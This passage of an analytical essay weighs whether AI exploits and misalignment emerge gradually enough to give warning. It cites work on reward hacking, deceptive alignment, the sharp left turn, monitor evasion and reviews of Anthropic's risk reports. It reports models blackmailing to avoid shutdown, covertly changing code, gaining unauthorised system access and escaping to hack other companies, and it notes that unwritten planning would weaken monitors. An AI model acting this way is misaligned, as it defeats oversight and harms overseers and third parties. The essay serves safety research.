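Paul Christiano, who led language model alignment work at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, has argued carefully for gradual change. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI system, someone will have built a slightly weaker one that already has large effects. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he applied similar reasoning to safety. He accepted that developers may get only one try at aligning the first system able to overpower people, but argued that they can still learn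 from experiments and failures before then.

The gradualist case is strongest when exploits share steps. A dangerous exploit rarely needs entirely new skills, and a milder one may use some of the same steps. If an agent gets each step right half the time, it completes the eight-step exploit described earlier in 0.4% of attempts and a milder one that needs only four of those steps in 6%. In twenty attempts at each, a developer has an 8% chance of seeing the full exploit succeed at least once and a 72% chance of seeing the milder one succeed.

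Training also tends to find easy exploits first. In Wu and Tang's experiment, clumsy tampering appeared well before reliable tampering. A developer who samples thousands of attempts, or extrapolates from the riskiest queries, can estimate success rates that would show up as zero in an ordinary test.

Schaeffer's claim that people should be able to see artificial general intelligence coming supports the gradualists only indirectly. Stanford HAI presented it as a reason not to worry about creating such a system by accident. But general intelligence is about the easiest thing to forecast, because it averages over many skills that improve at different times. An exploit may depend on one or two skills, so an accurate forecast of the average can still miss it.

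Gradual change reassures Christiano less than it does some others. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described a future in which people notice and repair bad proxies for a while, until the systems become too complex for anyone to keep up. He also pointed out that if developers are good at stopping small failures, the medium-sized failures that might persuade people to act may never happen. This is a problem for the gradualist reply, because patching a failure can also remove the warning it would have given.

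### Steinhardt's middle position

Jacob Steinhardt expects surprising changes but thinks people can predict some of them. In 2021, he argued in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* that emergence lets machine learning systems change quickly. His later series, *More Is Different for AI*, argues that larger scale has repeatedly produced qualitative changes and will produce more.

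Steinhardt's definition of emergence doesn't require a sharp change. He counts as emergent both the chain reaction that starts once a certain amount of uranium is in one place and the gradual spread of specialised trades in a growing population. His main evidence from machine learning is four historical examples. In an *Appendix* to the series, he admits that extrapolating from four cases is "pretty sketchy" and looks for support in other sciences, especially biology, where he finds emergence very common. This makes it more plausible that strong systems will have exploits that weak ones lack. It is weaker evidence that the exploits will arrive suddenly, since many of the changes he has in mind are gradual.

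*Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* offers two rules for predicting new abilities. The first is that an ability is likely to appear if it would lower the training loss, even if current models show little of it. The second is that complex strategies tend to replace simple ones as models grow. Steinhardt notes that the first rule explains arithmetic better than it explains chain-of-thought prompting, which he needs the second rule to explain.

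Developers can apply the rules to a coding agent by asking what it could start doing to raise its score, and which of its simple habits a more complex strategy could beat. The answers are candidate exploits to test for. Steinhardt used this kind of reasoning to identify deception and long-term planning, and thought it more likely than not that both would lead to reward hacking in future models.

He also listed mild deception already visible in early 2023, such as chatbots saying that a question had no single right answer when it clearly had one. He distinguished this from "stark" deception, such as creating fake accounts on a web forum, which nobody could mistake for an error or ordinary agreeableness. Gradualists would expect the mild form to come first too. But if human raters overlook mild deception and punish stark deception heavily, the system has different incentives for each. The frequency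 of mild deception would then be of little help in predicting when stark deception will begin to increase the system's reward, because that depends on how often it could go undetected.

### Blocked exploits and sharp left turns

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, doubts that fixing mild failures teaches developers enough. He argues in Arbital's entry *Nearest unblocked strategy* that when designers penalize a system's best option because it is undesirable, the next-best option is often the most similar one that avoids the penalty.

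For example, an agent might have four exploits with average rewards of 0.95, 0.93, 0.85 and 0.6, while honest work earns 0.8. Its developers block the top three, and the agent turns to honest work. Then a more skilled version of the agent earns 0.9 from the fourth exploit, so it cheats again even though the tests haven't changed. The developers could easily have concluded that they had fixed the objective, when they had only blocked the exploits that earned more than honest work at the time.

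The experiment by Beigi and colleagues partly supports this. When they closed two of three loopholes, their model switched to the third. But a fully correct reward cut hacking to 3%, so Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger against patches than against correcting the objective. The two sides then disagree about whether developers can write a correct objective for difficult real work.

MIRI also argues that progress can be too quick for mild failures to be useful. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out that within a year, AI went from never winning a Go match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best.

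However, match results make progress look more abrupt than it is. Under the standard rating formula, a player 400 points weaker than an opponent wins 9% of games, and one 400 points stronger wins 91%. In a best-of-five match, the chances are 0.7% and 99.3%. A program whose rating climbed steadily through those 800 points would appear to go from hopeless to unbeatable, but anyone tracking the rating would see the steady improvement. This kind of tracking is possible because Go has a known goal and an agreed scale, and an unknown exploit has neither. The example is better evidence that the time between weak and overwhelming performance can be short than that the change comes without warning.

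In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the broader prediction that a system's abilities will at some point start to work far outside the situations it was trained on, while its good behaviour will not carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn", a phrase Stanford HAI used differently, for jumps on a benchmark graph. Soares compares AI training to evolution, which shaped humans to have descendants. Human abilities then extended to farming and spaceflight, but humans also invented contraception. If he is right, developers could fix every mild failure before the turn and still have methods that stop working after it.

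Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, then at DeepMind, split this claim into three parts in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model* (2022): abilities might improve in many areas at once, alignment methods might fail as this happens, and people might be unable to intervene. Someone can accept one part and reject the others. Quintin Pope disputes the analogy to human evolution in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argues that human abilities took off because culture let people pass on what they had learned, most of which had been lost with each generation before then. AI developers already preserve what their models learn, so he sees no reason to expect a similar jump.

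In recent security tests, GPT-6 Astra improved greatly at attacking networks but hardly at all at avoiding detection, which gives some support to those who doubt a simultaneous leap. But much of its hacking ability came from general improvements that developers had not aimed at security, so Soares's concern is hard to dismiss.

### Partial credit for an exploit nobody has imagined

The metric critique helps catch new exploits early only if someone can award partial credit, which requires knowing what success looks like. More generally, Wei points out that nobody knows the full range of abilities models have already acquired, because nobody has tested every possible task.

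If nobody has imagined an exploit, researchers often can't build a smooth metric for it until someone has seen it. Finding such a metric later shows that the change was gradual in some respect, but not that anyone could have used the metric as a warning.

Automating safety research doesn't remove the problem. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce known alignment failures that researchers could already measure. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too recent to have a benchmark.

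Gradualists can reply that developers don't need to predict the specific exploit. Many exploits require a model to work out what its evaluator checks, find information it wasn't meant to use, or recover from mistakes in a long plan. Developers can test these abilities separately. The PRIME precursors, which include predicting what a test will accept, rose before hacking did, though researchers checked them against only a few closely related loopholes.

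This reply is good but incomplete. Honest engineers also need to understand tests and recover from mistakes, so every capable agent will eventually score highly on these ingredient skills. A high score indicates that many exploits may be within the agent's reach, but it can't predict which one the agent will use, or when. It would be a good reason to strengthen held-out tests and tighten permissions, but a poor reason to stop a particular training run.

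Developers can also measure how readily a model discovers flaws it has not been told about. *Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs* trained models on five games, each with a different loophole that the researchers knew about but the models had to find. The models consistently learned to exploit these loopholes.

Planted loopholes could help estimate how many real ones reviewers miss. Software testers have long used this method for ordinary bugs. Suppose an agent uses ten planted loopholes, with each use recorded automatically, and reviewers who don't know about them notice eight. If the same reviewers also notice four exploits that nobody planted, they have probably missed about one more, because they seem to catch 80%. This is likely an underestimate, since someone thought of the planted loopholes, and the real ones may be stranger and so harder to notice.

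Thought experiments can identify more failures for developers to test for. In *ML systems will have weird failure modes*, Steinhardt explores deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. He says he usually starts as a sceptic, and that thinking about emergence removes some but not all of his scepticism. Simulations can also identify failures, using real models. A year after reporting that models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described four more failures, including covertly changing code and mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later.

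How much warning developers can expect therefore depends on whether they know the exploit as well as on how suddenly it arrives:

| | Known exploit | Exploit nobody has described |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual onset** | Developers can measure its success rate in a practice environment and forecast it, perhaps several models ahead. | Rare or clumsy cases come first, but they are a warning only if someone notices them in transcripts or held-out scores. |
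| **Sharp onset** | Actual use gives little notice. Tests of the separate steps, or of the whole exploit on request, may give more. | Rising general ingredients may suggest that something is close. Otherwise the first sign is the exploit in use. |

The no-warning argument is strongest in the bottom right cell. That cell becomes more important as developers block the exploits they know about, because a larger share of the remaining danger then comes from exploits they don't know about.

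### When one success is enough

Harm may rise suddenly even if an ability rises smoothly. An agent that edits a test file slightly more often does slightly more damage. But an agent that tries to copy its own parameters to an outside computer does little harm until it succeeds, and a single success may be impossible to undo.

An exploit's rarity is less reassuring when an agent is widely used. If an exploit works once in a million uses and people run the agent ten million times, they should expect about ten successes. Those ten cases are a useful early sample if the exploit is only a nuisance, but if it causes irreversible harm, even one is too many.

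Monitoring can provide a warning if attempts fail often enough before one works. Let d be the chance that monitors catch an attempt, and s the chance that an uncaught attempt succeeds. If the developer shuts the agent down at the first detection and the agent otherwise keeps trying, the chance that it succeeds before anyone catches it is

$$\frac{(1-d)\,s}{d+(1-d)\,s}$$

With d at 20% and s at 5%, this is 17%. If s rises to 50% while the monitors stay the same, it rises to 67%. A developer who had tested the monitors on the weaker agent would have measured their detection rate correctly but still overestimated the protection they gave.

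### A safety judgement that depends on limited ability

These problems affect a real assessment, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

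The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't remove anything.

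Sudden improvement matters most when risk is low because a model's abilities are limited. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post, shows that much of Anthropic's reasoning starts from weaker models. Earlier models had similar training and showed no severe, pervasive misalignment, so Anthropic considers it unlikely in the newer ones. This argument relies on another claim, that models are unlikely to be able to evade oversight secretly. If models can't hide misalignment, then not observing it is good evidence that it is absent.

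How strongly a clean record suggests that a model is aligned depends on the chance that oversight would have caught misalignment. If we start with a 10% suspicion that a model is misaligned, a clean record lowers it to about 1% if oversight would have caught the misalignment 90% of the time, but only to about 9% if oversight would have caught it 10% of the time. A sudden gain in the ability to hide misalignment would therefore make a new model more dangerous and its clean record less informative.

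According to the post, Anthropic also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe. This is the conjunction argument again, and it weakens quickly as models become more reliable at each step.

METR has also tested Anthropic's monitoring. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks at the company acting as a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. That protection would weaken if a model could plan without writing its plan down.

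### Recognising a warning and acting on it

Developers can set a warning threshold in advance and still disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic has such a threshold for models that speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, nearly four months after that date.

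Poor evidence can also make it hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but asked for more leading indicators, meaning measurements that change before the ability arrives.

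Developers can miss warnings that are already in their records. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* set out changes it was making in response. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but the search was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August the company found a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and dated from January, before Mythos Preview was announced. The incident is ambiguous evidence about the model's intentions, because the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it shows more clearly that a company can hold a record of serious misbehaviour for seven months without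 knowing it.

OpenAI's experience in the same summer offers evidence for both sides. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents began breaking loose inside the company in May, were widely active online by June, and started hacking other companies in July. Gradualists predict this kind of escalation from milder to more serious failures. The milder failures came about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, yet X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the attack caught OpenAI unawares. It also reports that the company announced on 18 August, after the attack, that it would slow development.

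In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning after the incidents, so companies can act on a warning once it is serious enough. But she thinks it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even a few months ahead, or to tell whether training has taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. A developer who trains a model until the warning signs disappear has made those signs another proxy objective, and may have taught the model to avoid showing them.
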